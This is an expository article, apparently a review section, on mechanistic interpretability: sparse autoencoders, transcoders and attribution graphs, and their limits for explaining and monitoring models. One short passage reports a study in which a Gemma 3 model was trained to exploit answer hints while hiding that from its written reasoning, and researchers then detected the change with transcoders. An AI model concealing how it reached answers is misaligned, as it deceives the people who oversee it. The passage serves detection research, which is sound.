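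Describing the whole arrangement can make a computation much simpler to state and to predict. One rotation explains how a head compares any count with any width, whereas a list of features needs a separate entry for each pair of latents. After finding one such head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that there had to be others, because a single head couldn't supply enough curvature. This would have been hard to predict from a table of pairwise weights. If most of a network's computation works this way, single directions are the wrong basic unit for a dictionary, and annotations would only partly make up for it.

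It is unknown how much of a model's representation is arranged this way. The nine manifolds in Llama were mostly for concepts that the researchers expected to vary continuously. The search through Mistral's latents began with no such list and found very little. Bassi and Tomar's *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* examined bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers in three open models. It found clear curves with local latents where a model could work out the quantity from the tokens themselves. Where the model had to combine information from several positions or extract meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape, so no simple curve could replace the list of features.

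## Why is a description of activations not yet a description of mechanisms?

The weights and nonlinear functions between layers turn one activation into the next, and a mechanism is a part of this computation. Sharkey and colleagues object that sparse dictionary learning doesn't decompose these weights and functions. Its latents describe a mechanism's inputs and outputs, so a dictionary could record every feature in a layer, along with their arrangement, and still leave out what the network does with them. Finding the mechanism takes further analysis once the dictionary is ready.

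Two tiny networks illustrate the difference between describing activations and describing mechanisms. Each takes two features, x and y, whose values are 0 or 1, and outputs the sum of two ReLU neurons. Network A's neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(y), while network B's compute ReLU(x − y) and ReLU(y − x). The two features never occur together in the dataset.

| Input (x, y) | Neurons in A | Neurons in B | Output of A | Output of B |
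|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 (not in the dataset) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |

On the dataset, the networks have identical activations in every layer, so a method that uses only activations can't distinguish them. Its dictionary could be perfect, with one latent for x, one for y and no error. But A counts the features, while B checks whether exactly one is present. Adding the missing input to the dataset would fix this case. In a real network with thousands of sparse features, there are millions of pairs, and the features in many of those pairs will never occur together in the text that researchers use.

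### Features of the activations and features of the model

In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) develop a related objection into an argument against decomposing any layer in isolation. They distinguish "features of the activations" from "features of the model". A feature of the activations helps explain the statistical pattern of the activations at one layer. One way to look for them is to find the description of the activations that takes the fewest bits.

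A feature of the model is something that the model's computation uses. To find such features, a researcher would look for the decomposition that gives the simplest causal graph of the whole model, with a node for each feature and a link wherever one feature helps to compute another. Chughtai and Bushnaq use four thought experiments to argue that SAEs, principal component analysis and other methods that work on one layer at a time will tend to find features of the activations rather than features of the model.

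### Patterns in the data that the network ignores

Suppose a network adds two numbers, x and y, and y happens to equal x² throughout the data. An SAE trained on the network's activations could assign latents to different sections of the curve y = x², even though nothing in the network depends on that curve.

Text contains more regularities than any network of limited size can use. The random networks that Heap and colleagues tested are the extreme case, because they had not learned to use any.

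For trained networks, the best evidence comes from end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the network's output. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024) compares them at layer 6 of GPT-2 small with ordinary SAEs and with a third kind, trained to match the network's activations in later layers as well as its output.

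| Dictionary | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, matching later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary dictionary needed 2.5 times as many active latents as the end-to-end one to reach about the same loss. Widening the ordinary dictionary or doubling its training text made no noticeable difference. This suggests that many of its latents describe variation that the network hardly uses.

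The plain end-to-end dictionary reproduced the activations of later layers poorly, so the network may have reached similar predictions through different computations. The third dictionary largely avoids this problem, since its errors in later layers were close to those of the ordinary dictionary. But all three scores are averages, so a latent that barely affects average loss could still matter on rare inputs.

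A researcher who suspects that a pattern belongs only to the data can test this by moving an activation off the pattern. In the example with x and y, the network would still add correctly. Training a dictionary on more layers wouldn't necessarily help. If a layer only rotates the plane that contains the curve, the curve remains, and a dictionary trained on both layers could divide it up in the same way.

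### Different ways to divide the same activations

Even when the network uses a pattern that the dictionary captures, the two may divide that pattern differently. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine a curve in a ten-dimensional space. An SAE approximates it with 500 latents, each active on a short stretch. The model uses only 100 directions, which are coarser than the SAE's over most of the curve but finer where later layers need precision.

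Suppose the curve is 1,000 units long and each of the 500 latents covers two units. The model could use 90 directions for the first 990 units, at 11 units each, and ten directions for the last ten, at one unit each. The dictionary is then finer than the model over 99% of the curve, but in the remaining 1%, each latent covers two stretches that the model treats differently. The dictionary's average resolution would not reveal this. The strengths of neighbouring latents might separate the two stretches, but the activations alone don't necessarily show that this part of the curve is important.

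Chughtai and Bushnaq's next example is composition, using red and blue squares and circles. Even if later layers read colour and shape separately, SAE training will favour four latents for the colour-shape combinations, with one active per object, over two colour latents and two shape latents, with two active per object. They doubt that adjusting the sparsity penalty would change this.

In a later exchange with readers, they conceded that combined latents aren't always sparser. If k colours and k shapes are active at once, describing every combination takes k² latents, while describing the colours and shapes separately takes 2k. Both take four latents at k = 2, but at k = 3 the combined description takes nine and the separate one takes six. This count assumes that every active colour goes with every active shape. Three objects that each have their own colour and shape would need only three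 combined latents.

Even with this concession, the sparsest description need not be the one the model uses. Suppose there are nine colours and nine shapes, with three of each active. A well-trained SAE should learn 18 separate latents, one for each colour and each shape. Later layers might still use the 81 colour-shape combinations, because these are more convenient for the next step of the computation.

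A researcher could learn from the activations alone that they can be split into colour and shape, but not whether later layers use the two separately. If colour and shape have separate directions that add together, the step from a blue square to a red square is the same as the step from a blue circle to a red circle. Even if the activations show this pattern, a later neuron might respond only to blue squares.

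The choice of latents still matters when a later neuron responds only to colour. The "blue square" and "blue circle" latents then affect that neuron equally, and a researcher can add them together. But the researcher has to study the later neuron first, and with ten shapes, the neuron has ten links from combined "blue" latents where one link from a single "blue" latent would do.

Even with artificial data, it can be hard to say which features are the true ones. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* used a network with two hidden dimensions to test whether the sparsity penalty makes SAEs learn combinations of features. In a discussion of the experiment, a reader worked through the mathematics, and the researcher agreed that the true features of the first dataset weren't the intended ones. The SAE therefore hadn't really learned combinations on that dataset.

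There may also be no single right way to decompose a layer's activations. Suppose a model represents 1,000 animals in a space of 50 dimensions, with one dimension for each attribute, such as size or furriness. Some later neurons retrieve facts about elephants, while others respond to anything large. The activation can be written as a sum of animal vectors or as a sum of attribute vectors, but adding the two sums would give twice the activation.

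If the dictionary lists animals, a neuron that reads size links to up to 1,000 entries, while if it lists attributes, a neuron that reads "elephant" links to up to 50. A dictionary with both sets at half strength links every neuron to both. One could reply that such a model has no concept of an elephant apart from its attributes, so the attributes are the real units. That is a fair description of the activations, but it makes the neurons that read "elephant" hard to understand, and those neurons are also part of the computation.

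### Unused directions in a calculation of x²

In the last thought experiment, a layer of ten ReLU neurons receives a number x, and the next set of weights combines their outputs into an approximation of x². Only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of neuron values affects the result, and the other nine are by-products of the calculation.

Here is one way to build such a layer. The neurons compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and so on up to ReLU(x − 9), and the output is the first neuron plus twice each of the others. At x = 3, the neurons have the values 3, 2 and 1, followed by seven zeros, so the output is

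3 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 9

A network's activations alone don't show which changes to them affect its output. For example, ten neurons can approximate x² for x from 0 to 10 if the kth neuron computes ReLU(x − k + 1) and the output weights are (1, 2, 2, …, 2). The result is exact at every whole number and off by at most ¼ in between. If x is spread evenly over this range, the first neuron has about 270 times the variance of the tenth, even though the output gives the tenth twice as much weight. Raising the first neuron's activation by 2 and lowering the second's by 1 leaves the output unchanged.

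In a network this small, the researcher can read the answer from the output weights. Chughtai and Bushnaq therefore describe a harder version, in which a layer of 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 such functions, each with ten neurons, and writes the results to a residual stream of 10,000 dimensions. Each neuron takes part in 20 functions on average, so the functions' ten-dimensional spaces overlap. An SAE trained on the neurons would probably find directions related to each function, since the activations cluster around these spaces. The latents could look meaningful, but few of them would line up with the directions the network uses, so their effects on the next layer would be complicated.

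How serious this problem is depends on which activations the dictionary is trained on. It is a serious worry for a dictionary trained on a layer's neurons, such as the first one that Bricken and colleagues published. A dictionary trained on the layer's output would avoid it, because the output weights remove the nine unused directions in the example before they reach the residual stream. The extra latents may also do limited harm to someone who only wants to know when the model is computing a square, because they would still fire on the right inputs.

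### What activations can still show

Chughtai and Bushnaq accept that their arguments aren't decisive, which is why they put "may be" in their title. A common reply is that later layers can act only on what reaches them. The activations at one layer of the residual stream, taken over all tokens, contain everything the rest of the network will use, so they are a natural place to start.

This is true, but the raw coordinates contain the same information with no reconstruction error, yet are still very hard to interpret. The difficulty is in finding the right way to divide the information. If a researcher has to study the later layers to find that division, studying the activations alone wasn't enough. The reply is a reasonable objection to the word "doomed", because a dictionary that is wrong in places could still be easier to correct than a list of neurons.

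Researchers can also test a latent by changing it and watching the output. This would distinguish networks A and B in the first thought experiment, since turning on both features at once gives outputs of 2 and 0 respectively. It works less well for testing whether a latent is the model's own unit, because changing a direction that is merely close to the right one, or a combination of several features, will also change the output. Researchers also need a candidate latent to test, so they can use this method to reject a bad latent but not to find a better one.

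Interventions can also mislead in a less obvious way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that changing part of an activation can have the expected effect by switching on a normally dormant pathway. Suppose an activation has one coordinate that tracks a feature, though the network doesn't use it, and another that controls the output but is always zero on real inputs.

A researcher might test whether a network reads a feature along the diagonal direction (1, 1). The activation is (1, 0) when the feature is present and (0, 0) when it is absent. Copying the diagonal part of the first activation into the second gives (0.5, 0.5), and the output rises from 0 to 0.5. This edit creates an activation that never occurs naturally, so the rise in output can wrongly suggest that the network reads the feature along the diagonal. Checking whether edited activations resemble real ones helps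 catch such cases.

A readable description seems useful for many purposes, such as flagging text about a topic, even if the model divides things differently. For example, it would be valuable to know that a model represents "red" and "square", whether it uses two features or one combined feature. But Chughtai and Bushnaq warn that readable latents may mislead even in monitoring, because they may have no clean causal relation to the model's behaviour. The risk is greatest on inputs unlike those tested, which is also where networks A and B differed.

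Studying the weights alone would not be enough either. A reader of the essay gives the example of a classifier that separates A from B. However well we know its weights, we can't judge whether it is safe until we know what A and B are, because the same weights could be safe for one problem and dangerous for another. Researchers therefore need examples of real inputs and the activations they produce, even if they start with the weights, as some newer methods do.

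### Why latents are hard to link across a layer

The usual plan is to decompose each layer first and then work out how the latents in one layer affect those in the next. But an MLP lies between these layers, and its nonlinear functions make the effect of one latent depend on the others.

A single ReLU neuron is enough to show this. Suppose two latents with strengths a and b feed a neuron that computes

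ReLU(a + b − 1)

and a latent in the next layer simply copies the neuron's value. Keep a at 0.5 and vary b. The slope is the change in output per unit of a small increase in a. Researchers often multiply it by a's strength to estimate how much a contributed.

| b | Output | Slope | Estimated contribution of a | Actual fall in output after removing a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
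| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first latent has the same strength in every row, but its effect ranges from nothing to the whole output. The estimate is also wrong in the middle row, because removing *a* takes the neuron past the point where it switches off. When both latents have strength 1, the output is 1, and removing either one brings it to 0. Each latent then seems responsible for the whole output, so their contributions add up to 2.

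Averaging over inputs doesn't solve the problem. If b is 1 on a tenth of the inputs and 0 on the rest, the average effect of a at strength 0.5 is 0.05, which isn't its effect on any single input. The average also doesn't show that the neuron needs both latents.

In a real MLP, a latent's direction usually affects many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Suppose that on one prompt, a latent for Polish surnames strongly activates a latent after the MLP. As *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains, the researcher still doesn't know whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether the Polish latent fires on other prompts without activating it. The paper proposes replacing the MLP with a transcoder, which makes part of each link between latents independent of the input.

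Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the links may be simpler than this suggests. They trained one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, then varied one input latent at a time and recorded how one output latent responded. In a sample of 10,000 pairs, 88% of the responses were straight lines, and another 10% were flat up to a threshold and then followed a straight line. In a separate test on a larger model, they lowered a latent by 1, a large change given the median strength of 2.5, and the slope correctly predicted the effect in 97.7% of cases.

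But they held all the other latents at the values they had on one input. In the one-neuron example, the response to a is also a straight line between 0 and 1 when b is fixed at 1, and a flat line when b is fixed at 0, so its slope depends on b. The finding therefore shows that slopes are a good guide to the links on one input, but not that the same links hold on other inputs.

### Too many links

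Even on one input, there may be too many links to follow. With 32 active latents on each side of an MLP, a single token can have 1,024 links. Ordinary SAE training penalizes having many active latents but not having many links between them. Farnik and colleagues added a penalty on the sizes of the slopes, which sharply reduced the number of strong links. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, and the latents remained about as easy to interpret.

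They also compared trained networks with random ones. With ordinary SAEs, the trained network had somewhat fewer strong links than the random network, and with the penalty, the difference was much larger. So ordinary latents partly match the network's computation, but a dictionary that takes the computation into account matches it considerably better, as we would expect if features of the activations differ from features of the model.

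Wider dictionaries add to the problem. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that splitting features into more latents multiplies the links between them, even when the layer does something very simple. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents on both sides of a layer raises the number of possible pairs from 268 million to 4.3 billion, although the layer's weights haven't changed.

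Some links between latents in different layers reflect no computation. The residual stream carries many features forward unchanged, but separately trained dictionaries may represent the same feature differently at each layer. If one latent at layer 5 corresponds to five narrower ones at layer 6, a graph will show five links even though the network has only kept a feature. In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by giving each layer's dictionary all the latents from earlier layers, plus some new ones. In these "staircase" dictionaries, between 55% and 75% of the active latents at a given layer came from earlier layers.

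To measure the benefit, they ranked the links between two dictionaries by influence, kept only the strongest, and recorded how much the model's predictions changed as they removed more links. In a language model with four layers and 216,000 parameters, the staircase design improved the score by about 60% relative to the number of possible links. That comparison favors wide dictionaries, which have more possible links. Without the adjustment, the staircase dictionaries did worse than ordinary ones across three of the four MLP blocks. The penalty on slopes improved the total score by 8.5%, with gains in two layers and losses in the other two.

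## Can dictionaries be linked into an account of the computation?

Counting the links between two dictionaries doesn't explain any particular behaviour. To explain one, researchers look for a circuit, a small set of latents and links that produces a given output, and then check it against the network. They have built circuits from SAEs, which leave the network's own layers in place between the latents, and from transcoders, which replace some of those layers with something easier to interpret.

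### Circuits of SAE latents

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) traced how Pythia-70M, a small language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. They trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer. They used pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and for each prompt measured m, the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is".

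A latent's score is its indirect effect on m. In principle, a researcher runs the model on "The teacher", sets one latent to the value it has on "The teachers", and records how much m changes. Doing this for every latent would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effect:

indirect effect ≈ (slope of m with respect to the latent) × (change in the latent)

If the slope is 0.5 and the latent rises from 1 to 3, the estimate is 1. The slope can change along the way, so they averaged it over ten points between the two values. They kept the latents whose estimates exceeded a threshold in absolute value, and chose links in a similar way. They also scored error nodes, which carry whatever the SAEs failed to reconstruct.

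To test a circuit, they held every node outside it at its average value over the dataset and computed

faithfulness = (m for the circuit − m with every node averaged) / (m for the full model − m with every node averaged)

Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. But some of those nodes were error nodes, and each error node is an entire vector that can carry far more information than one latent or neuron. Although the errors made up only 1 to 15% of the variance, performance fell sharply when Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes in the residual stream, and no circuit could reach its earlier level. Removing those at the MLP and attention outputs did less damage.

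The latents were important too. Removing only a few of them destroyed the model's performance on the task, even with every error node left in.

For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until the circuit had only 86 nodes, few enough to label by hand. The nodes seem to form a sensible procedure. Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect the end of the clause between the subject and the verb, where the model needs that information to choose the verb. However, the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so most of the model's behaviour depended on components outside it.

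The comparison with neurons now looks less favourable to SAEs. Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any coordinate of an activation, including those of an MLP's output, which have no particular reason to be meaningful. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, instead used the values inside the MLP, after its nonlinear function and before its final matrix. On the same task in Llama 3.1 8B, this made circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better way of estimating effects, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and closed the gap with SAEs trained on MLP outputs.

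Neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. But they are often polysemantic, so a small circuit of neurons may still be hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues did find small groups of neurons that map a city to its state, and they could change the model's answer by editing those neurons.

### What a transcoder adds

A transcoder avoids the difficulty of linking latents across an MLP by putting a single wide layer of sparse latents in the MLP's place. Each latent has an input direction, which determines when it fires, and an output direction, which it adds to the residual stream. Dunefsky and colleagues showed that the influence of latent i on a latent j in a later layer, at the same token, is then

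influence of i on j = zᵢ × (output direction of i · input direction of j)

where zᵢ is the strength of i on the current input. The dot product is the same on every input, so researchers can calculate it from the transcoders' weights without running the network.

Suppose latent j has input direction (1, 0.5) and fires when its total input exceeds 2, with a strength equal to the excess. Three earlier latents respond to Polish surnames, English surnames and street names. Their output directions are (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0), so their dot products with j's input direction are 1.1, 1.0 and −1.

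| Active latents | Total input to j | Strength of j |
|---|---|---|
| Polish surname at 3 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| English surname at 3 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Polish surname at 3, street name at 2 | 1.3 | 0 |

The dot products alone show that English surnames can also activate j, without anyone having to run a prompt that contains one. The same method works for the model's input. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied every token's embedding by the input direction of one latent in GPT-2 small. Fragments such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski" scored highest, so the latent probably responds to Polish and similar surnames.

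The formula gives only the input to j before its threshold, so in the last row the Polish latent still contributes 3.3 although j stays off. The formula also leaves out whatever the transcoder does not reproduce. Finally, it omits the rescaling that most models apply to the residual stream before each MLP, and that rescaling depends on the whole activation.

If feature i is active at an earlier token, an attention head has to move its output to the later token, and the feature's influence there is also proportional to the attention weight between the two tokens. Researchers can read that weight off for a given prompt, but the transcoder doesn't explain why the weight has that value.

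### Conflicting comparisons with SAEs

A transcoder has a harder task than an SAE trained on the same MLP's output, because it must predict that output from the MLP's input instead of copying it. Researchers disagree about how much this reduces accuracy. Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders at least as good as SAEs on three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In a blind comparison of 50 latents of each kind, they judged 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents interpretable.

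Lieberum and colleagues found that transcoders raised prediction loss more than SAEs did at equal L0 on Gemma 2 2B. They suggested that transcoders may work less well on larger models or with Gemma's gated MLPs, in which one set of values multiplies another. They also suspected that JumpReLU and other training improvements had helped SAEs more than transcoders.

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) added a "skip" connection, a linear map from the MLP's input to its output alongside the latents. The table shows how much each kind of dictionary raised the prediction loss.

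| Network | Active latents | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 1.60 | not tested | 0.53 |

Plain transcoders did worse than SAEs here, as in Gemma Scope, while skip transcoders did better. The plain transcoder also got worse with more active latents, which suggests that something went wrong in training. Both kinds of transcoder had latents that were easier to describe than SAE latents. On Pythia-160M with 32 active latents, their descriptions were 85 to 86% accurate in one test, compared with 75% for the SAE. Absorption was about as common as in SAEs. But the skip connection carries part of the layer's effect through a dense matrix that no latent describes.

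A transcoder could score well on loss and readability without finding the right units. To test whether transcoders find them, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on children's stories. Each MLP had 8,192 neurons, of which only eight could be active at a time, so the correct dictionary was the list of neurons. They then trained a transcoder and an SAE on the middle layer, both with the correct number of latents and correct sparsity. The transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower than the SAE's. The average cosine between a neuron's true output direction and the closest latent was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE.

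This is good evidence that training on the computation helps, although the test favours transcoders because the model's MLP has almost the same form as one. An average cosine of 0.71 barely passes the lenient threshold that researchers use to match latents between seeds, so the typical match was only fair even though conditions were nearly ideal.

In ordinary models, some transcoder latents may just be the network's own neurons, as the subtitle of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) suggests ("Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise"). Such latents would be faithful to the network, but researchers could have found them without training a dictionary.

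### How to build an attribution graph

Anthropic's attribution graphs are the most developed use of transcoders. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the six-step method and tests it on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents write to later layers as well as their own. The largest for Haiku had 30 million latents, with about 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.
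2. Put the transcoder in place of all the MLPs. The result is a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, which excluded easy ones.
3. Choose one prompt and correct the replacement model on it. Researchers add the missing error at every layer and token, and fix the attention patterns and rescaling factors at the values they have in the original. The corrected model gives exactly the original's output on that prompt.
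4. Draw the graph. Its nodes are the active latents, the input tokens, the errors and the possible outputs. Each link is the strength of the earlier node times a fixed weight, and the links into a latent add up to its input before the threshold.
5. Remove the nodes and links with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the number of links about 500-fold, and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.
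6. Label the remaining latents, group similar ones by hand, and test the resulting account on the original model.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The resulting graph has a path from latents for Dallas to latents for Texas, which combine with latents for capitals to promote "Austin". It also has a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both two-step reasoning and a shortcut.

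The exact match in the third step comes from the error nodes, so it doesn't measure how good the dictionary is. Ameisen and colleagues measure that with a replacement score, the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens rather than to error nodes. On one representative prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 and a set of per-layer transcoders with the same total number of latents scored 0.37. They were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78, on a more lenient measure called completeness, the share of direct inputs to important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes.

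Path length helps explain the difference. If a fifth of the input to every node comes from errors, a two-step path keeps 0.8², or 64%, of the influence, and a four-step path keeps 41%. On another example prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders.

Shorter paths are also easier to read, but they can leave out real steps. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a seven-step chain of latents for Copenhagen, and the cross-layer graph reduced this chain to latents in the first layer. In the per-layer graph, latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the original model does the same, the cross-layer graph omits that interaction.

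### How often the graphs help, and who uses them

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. They say that even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Some failures come from error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware, with the request written in scrambled spelling, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Other failures come from inactive latents. Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, and latents for familiar people suppress them. To explain why Haiku answered a question, a researcher may need to know why the "unable to answer" latents stayed off, but the graph normally includes only active latents. Comparing two similar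 prompts, one about a known person and one about an invented name, can reveal the missing latents, but only if the researcher already suspects they exist.

Splitting makes the graphs harder to generalise across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no latent was active on all twelve. Grouping latents by hand gets around this on a single prompt, but a different set may be active on the next one.

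Researchers outside Anthropic have also adopted circuit tracing. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for open models, with an interactive viewer on Neuronpedia. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, then published replications and extensions there. Some later work uses ordinary per-layer transcoders instead of cross-layer ones. For example, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which studies whether Qwen3 models plan ahead, uses per-layer transcoders with 163,840 latents each. Compute may be one reason, since Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 GPU.

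*DifFRACT* (2026) also applies the method beyond text, tracing circuits in the image generator FLUX.1. In its six comparisons, transcoders were as good as SAEs or slightly better. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained a Gemma 3 model to exploit hints about the right answer without mentioning them in its written reasoning. They then looked for anomalies in the altered model using cross-layer transcoders made for the original. This use is less demanding because the latents only have to show that something has changed, and their links don't have to match the model's own steps.

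### The same outputs by a different route

Many procedures can sort a list, and you can't tell from the sorted list which one was used. A transcoder can likewise match an MLP's outputs while calculating them differently. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrated this with a layer that takes the absolute value of each input. Two ReLU neurons per input are enough, one for positive values and one for negative, and transcoders normally found this solution.

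Olah then repeated one data point, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it made up about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra latent for that point alone, and the ordinary latents for its three coordinates shifted so that they no longer fired on it. This lowers the sparsity penalty because one latent is active on the point instead of three. Nothing in the original layer corresponds to the extra latent.

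For example, the extra latent could fire at strength ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and add that amount to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated point, its strength is 1 and the outputs are correct. If x₁ drops to 0.9, the true outputs are 0.9, 1 and 1, but the latent gives 0.9 for all three, so its slopes around the point are wrong.

Olah therefore tried penalising differences in slope between the transcoder and the original layer. This removed the extra latent, though some of the other latents were still slightly wrong. Olah presents the note as preliminary and doesn't recommend matching the slopes perfectly in a real model, because superposition probably adds small slopes that don't correspond to any mechanism.

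Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom to depart from the model's own computation, because a latent in an early layer can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) tests this in a toy model with known Boolean logic, where the transcoders rewrote multi-step circuits as sums of one-step circuits.

A small circuit shows why sparsity encourages this. Suppose that the first MLP computes h, which is 1 when inputs A and B are both on, and the second computes y, which is 1 when h and a third input, C, are both on. A faithful dictionary has a latent for h and a latent for y, and both are active when A, B and C are all on. A cross-layer transcoder could instead use two latents in the first layer:

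- P = ReLU(A + B − C − 1), which writes h to the first MLP's output;
- Q = ReLU(A + B + C − 2), which writes h to the first MLP's output and y to the second's.

P fires when A and B are on without C, and Q fires when all three are on. Together they reproduce both MLP outputs exactly on all eight possible inputs, with at most one latent active at a time. The sparsity penalty therefore favours them, and more data wouldn't help, because they are already correct on every input. But a graph made from them shows y coming directly from A, B and C, and omits that the network first computes h and then uses it.

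Bushnaq and colleagues object to explaining a network through a replacement at all. Latents have a different mathematical form from the layers they stand in for, so it is hard to translate a statement about latents into one about the network's weights and nonlinear functions. They argue that explaining an attribution graph is therefore not the same as explaining the network's own computational graph. In practice, the replacement gives little guidance on which weights to edit to change a behaviour, or on how the network will behave with a different kind of input.

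### Interference between weights

The transcoder's main advantage was that researchers could read part of each link from the weights, and that part would hold on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call these parts virtual weights and found most of them hard to use. For a latent that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest virtual weights connected it to latents with no clear relation to games.

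The cause is interference. All the latents share one residual stream, so every pair overlaps to some degree. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.02, but with a million latents, each one would have about 60 links at least four times that size by chance. A link has no effect if its two latents are never active on the same input, but the weights alone aren't enough to identify such links.

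One solution is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often the two latents fire together:

adjusted weight = virtual weight × (average of zᵢzⱼ) / (average of zⱼ)

If i and j never fire together, the adjusted weight is zero. For the game latent, this adjustment removed many of the unrelated links and left mostly sensible ones. But it also removes real links in which i prevents j from firing, because those two latents never fire together. Some tiny virtual weights also became strong links just because their latents often fire together, so the adjusted weight partly reflects patterns in the text again.

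Restricting the analysis to a narrow task reduces the problem. Ameisen and colleagues kept only the latents that were active on additions of numbers below 100, and most of the remaining links made sense. For example, latents for last digits of 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 both feed latents for answers ending in 5. Outside such narrow tasks, the links in an attribution graph are mostly known only for the prompt it was built from. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* also lists a later toy model of interference weights, from July 2025.

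### What interventions on the original model can show

Anthropic's researchers accept that a replacement model may work differently from the original model, and they treat each graph as a set of hypotheses to test. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues intervened on the original model, suppressing the latents for Texas and switching on those for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". They had chosen the labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

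Wider tests also support the graphs, at least over short distances. When Ameisen and colleagues removed one latent and recorded the change in another, the graph's estimate of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. When they made the same changes in the corrected replacement and in the original model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. After many layers, the effects agreed much less, especially in size, and larger dictionaries did worse.

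Several choices make the tests easier to pass. Researchers usually change a whole group of latents at once, often by setting them to negative values, and try several ranges of layers before choosing the one with the largest effect. They hold activations fixed within that range, so direct effects there automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trust changes to the model's final output most.

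A graph can predict the output correctly and still misrepresent how the network computes it. In the circuit with A, B and C, suppressing everything that Q writes removes both h and y. The output changes as the graph predicts, so this test doesn't reveal the graph's error. Suppressing only what Q writes to the first MLP's output would reveal it, because y would disappear along with h in the network, while the replacement would still write y. To catch this kind of mistake, researchers have to intervene on separate layers and compare the intermediate steps as well as the output.

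Defenders also point out that a transcoder can't diverge very far from the network's computation. Olah notes that each one has to predict the network's real activations after a single nonlinear step. Similarly, a sorting program that had to match another's memory after every step would probably be the same program. The argument is good for per-layer transcoders but weaker for cross-layer ones, whose latents can skip steps.

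The essay on Neuronpedia by Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath compares the work to biology, where understanding a complex system is closer to natural science than to engineering. By that standard, the Dallas result is useful because it identifies an intermediate step that the model uses on that prompt. It would not be enough for someone who needs to rule out every other route to the answer. Ameisen and colleagues' long-term goal is a graph whose units and links hold on all inputs, and they say their current graphs fall short of it.

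### Attention

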